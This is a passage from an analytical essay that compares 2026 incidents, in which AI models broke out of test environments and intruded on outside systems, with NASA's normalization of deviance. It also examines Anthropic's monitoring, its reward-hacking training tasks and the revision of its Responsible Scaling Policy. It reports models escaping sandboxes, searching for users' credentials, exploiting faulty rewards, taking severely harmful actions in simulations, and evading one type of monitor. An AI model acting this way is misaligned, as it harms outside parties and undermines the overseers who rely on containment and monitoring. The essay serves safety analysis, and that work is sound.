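The label matters because an operational failure calls for better test environments, while a fault in the model could reappear elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a position between people who see a security problem and those who see a crisis in controlling AI. Anthropic's two reports suggest that both kinds of failure contributed. Anthropic adopted a more serious label within six weeks, whereas NASA's labels for foam had mostly become milder over the years.

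### Whether anyone had come to accept the danger

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection before July, so they had not come to accept it. The first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of seeing no intrusions. The shuttle's left bipod ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten, often enough for people to get used to it.

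Anthropic did, however, have records of intrusions that nobody had examined, just as NASA had photographs of two bipod foam losses that nobody noticed until after Columbia. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterward, though it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. It had also relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment.

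Anthropic already knew about milder forms of the behavior and had described them in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For example, one model had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. This is closer to O-ring erosion, because the company saw a fault, judged it tolerable and released the models. Its checks before release did not show that the fault could become so severe. In September Anthropic wrote that the incidents were not a new kind of failure. NASA might have used that finding to call them in-family and dismiss them, but Anthropic treated them as serious.

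OpenAI's case has the clearest warnings. The company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But normalization involves examining a warning and deciding it is acceptable, not just missing it. To call this case normalization, we would need to know whether OpenAI's staff had discussed earlier escapes and come to regard them as ordinary.

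Anthropic's account of its training contains a better candidate, a freeze that resembles NASA's decision to ground the shuttles over cracked fuel liners. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, but some tasks are faulty and reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments and allowed them back only after repairs. But Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for too long.

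Here Anthropic had a standard for its training, and people explained away evidence that the training did not meet it. The account does not show whether such dismissals became more common, which would be the best sign of drift. They could also have been honest mistakes by people who had seen many false alarms. Anthropic noticed the problem and began tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, but its July and August reports do not use Vaughan's term.

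### What Anthropic changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused its tests and some of its training, improved the isolation of its riskiest test environments and added monitors that can stop a run. It now asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model exactly what it may and may not attack. It also signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently for at least eight weeks with access to employees and confidential information.

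These measures address the failures Anthropic found, but they are incomplete. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records and found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although others would have caught it.

Anthropic also built a simulation of that incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but without a fixed limit people may start judging each model only against the one before it, as NASA judged foam shedding after STS-87 only against earlier flights. Anthropic has not done so here, since it called the newer models' rates concerning. Before it tests the next model, it could publish the rate of severely harmful actions at which it would delay a release, which would make drift easier to spot.

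### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards aren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it would grade itself on but did not have to meet.

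Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic acknowledged another weakness in the old policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. NASA's rules had a similar effect in 2002, when logging the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed the next launch.

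The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also objected that Anthropic would still largely be judging itself.

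Williams and Freund became more positive about the change on closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. A footnote in the earlier policy, which Anthropic broadened in its second version, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. That is a reasonable defense of the change, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people had understood.

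The decision to drop the pause does not look much like the normalization of deviance. Anthropic changed the rule publicly and all at once, and it gave its reasons, whereas NASA's limits drifted flight by flight. A closer parallel is the 2005 proposal to write an exception into NASA's debris rules so the tank would not need a waiver.

Another change in the same revision looks more like a shifting limit. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company promised to explain how it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps only a higher one, for models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the old threshold was badly designed or had become inconvenient.

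They can check the new reports on risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This does not mean that METR considered the risk high, but Thiokol's conclusions about the O-rings also went further than its evidence.

The revision may matter most because it makes growing danger harder to notice. Even a fixed threshold set in the wrong place forces people to notice when they cross it. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) reports that METR's Chris Painter warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment that sets off an alarm. His warning is close to Vaughan's theory.

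The test that Barkett and colleagues propose gives no clear answer for this revision, because the difficulty of measuring capabilities was new information about safety, while the worry about rivals was competitive. A longer series of changes would be more useful. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. Frequent revision could mean either learning or drift, and telling which would require comparing each version's changes with the events just before it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that across the industry, companies seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with a release. But the group looks specifically for changes and violations, so it may pay less attention to commitments that companies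 keep.

### How AI companies compare with NASA

The table compares the conditions that mattered most at NASA with those at AI companies in 2026.

| | Shuttle program | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | No debris from the tank and no erosion of the O-rings | Policies that each company writes and can revise, often without numerical limits on how a model may behave |
| Independent power to stop | None before Columbia, then a technical authority that the Administrator could overrule | Outside reviewers such as METR can criticize a company but not stop its work |
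| Records of near misses | Databases that left out some foam losses because of how managers had labeled them | Detailed records of tests, though Anthropic had reviewed only a sample |
| Pressure | Budget cuts and the space station schedule | Competition among companies, and between the United States and China |
| Public disclosure | Detailed investigations after accidents | Mostly voluntary reports, some within days or weeks |

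Outside review depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. The researchers published a 91-page report. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public. KQED reports that the incident fell outside California's AI law.

Safety staff inside a company may also lack independence. In August, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could weaken oversight, but Naval Reactors also spread safety work throughout its organization. It matters more whether the people who now have those duties can delay a release.

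METR has asked companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The industry can learn from these cases before a disaster, but it would learn less if companies investigated only those that caused harm, as NASA often did with debris strikes.

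Companies may also apply weaker safeguards to models they use internally than to those they sell. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that internal safeguards have often not been in place (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). The 2026 incidents showed that an internal model can still reach the outside world.

AI companies have some advantages over NASA. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, but no other organization flew shuttles whose problems could have warned NASA. Anthropic could stop its tests in a day and rerun an incident many times with small changes. NASA could not stop Columbia's flight after launch, and investigators could test only parts of the accident.

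Having many rivals also makes it harder for AI companies to be cautious. When NASA grounded the shuttle, it lost time and money, but no competitor took over its flights. An AI company that pauses alone may fall behind others it considers less careful, so it can argue that continuing is safer. NASA's managers had a similar argument for launching Starliner, because a second spacecraft would make the space station safer. The argument may be correct in both cases, but people can use it to justify almost any risk.

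Recklessness in an AI model is harder to measure than erosion in an O-ring, which engineers could take out of its joint and inspect directly. Test results may depend on how realistic the test seems, and Anthropic warned that its simulations might not predict what models do in the real world.

AI models also change much faster than the shuttle did. New versions give developers frequent chances to correct a fault, but a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next than one shuttle flight was about another. Anthropic has found that some studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies produce results.
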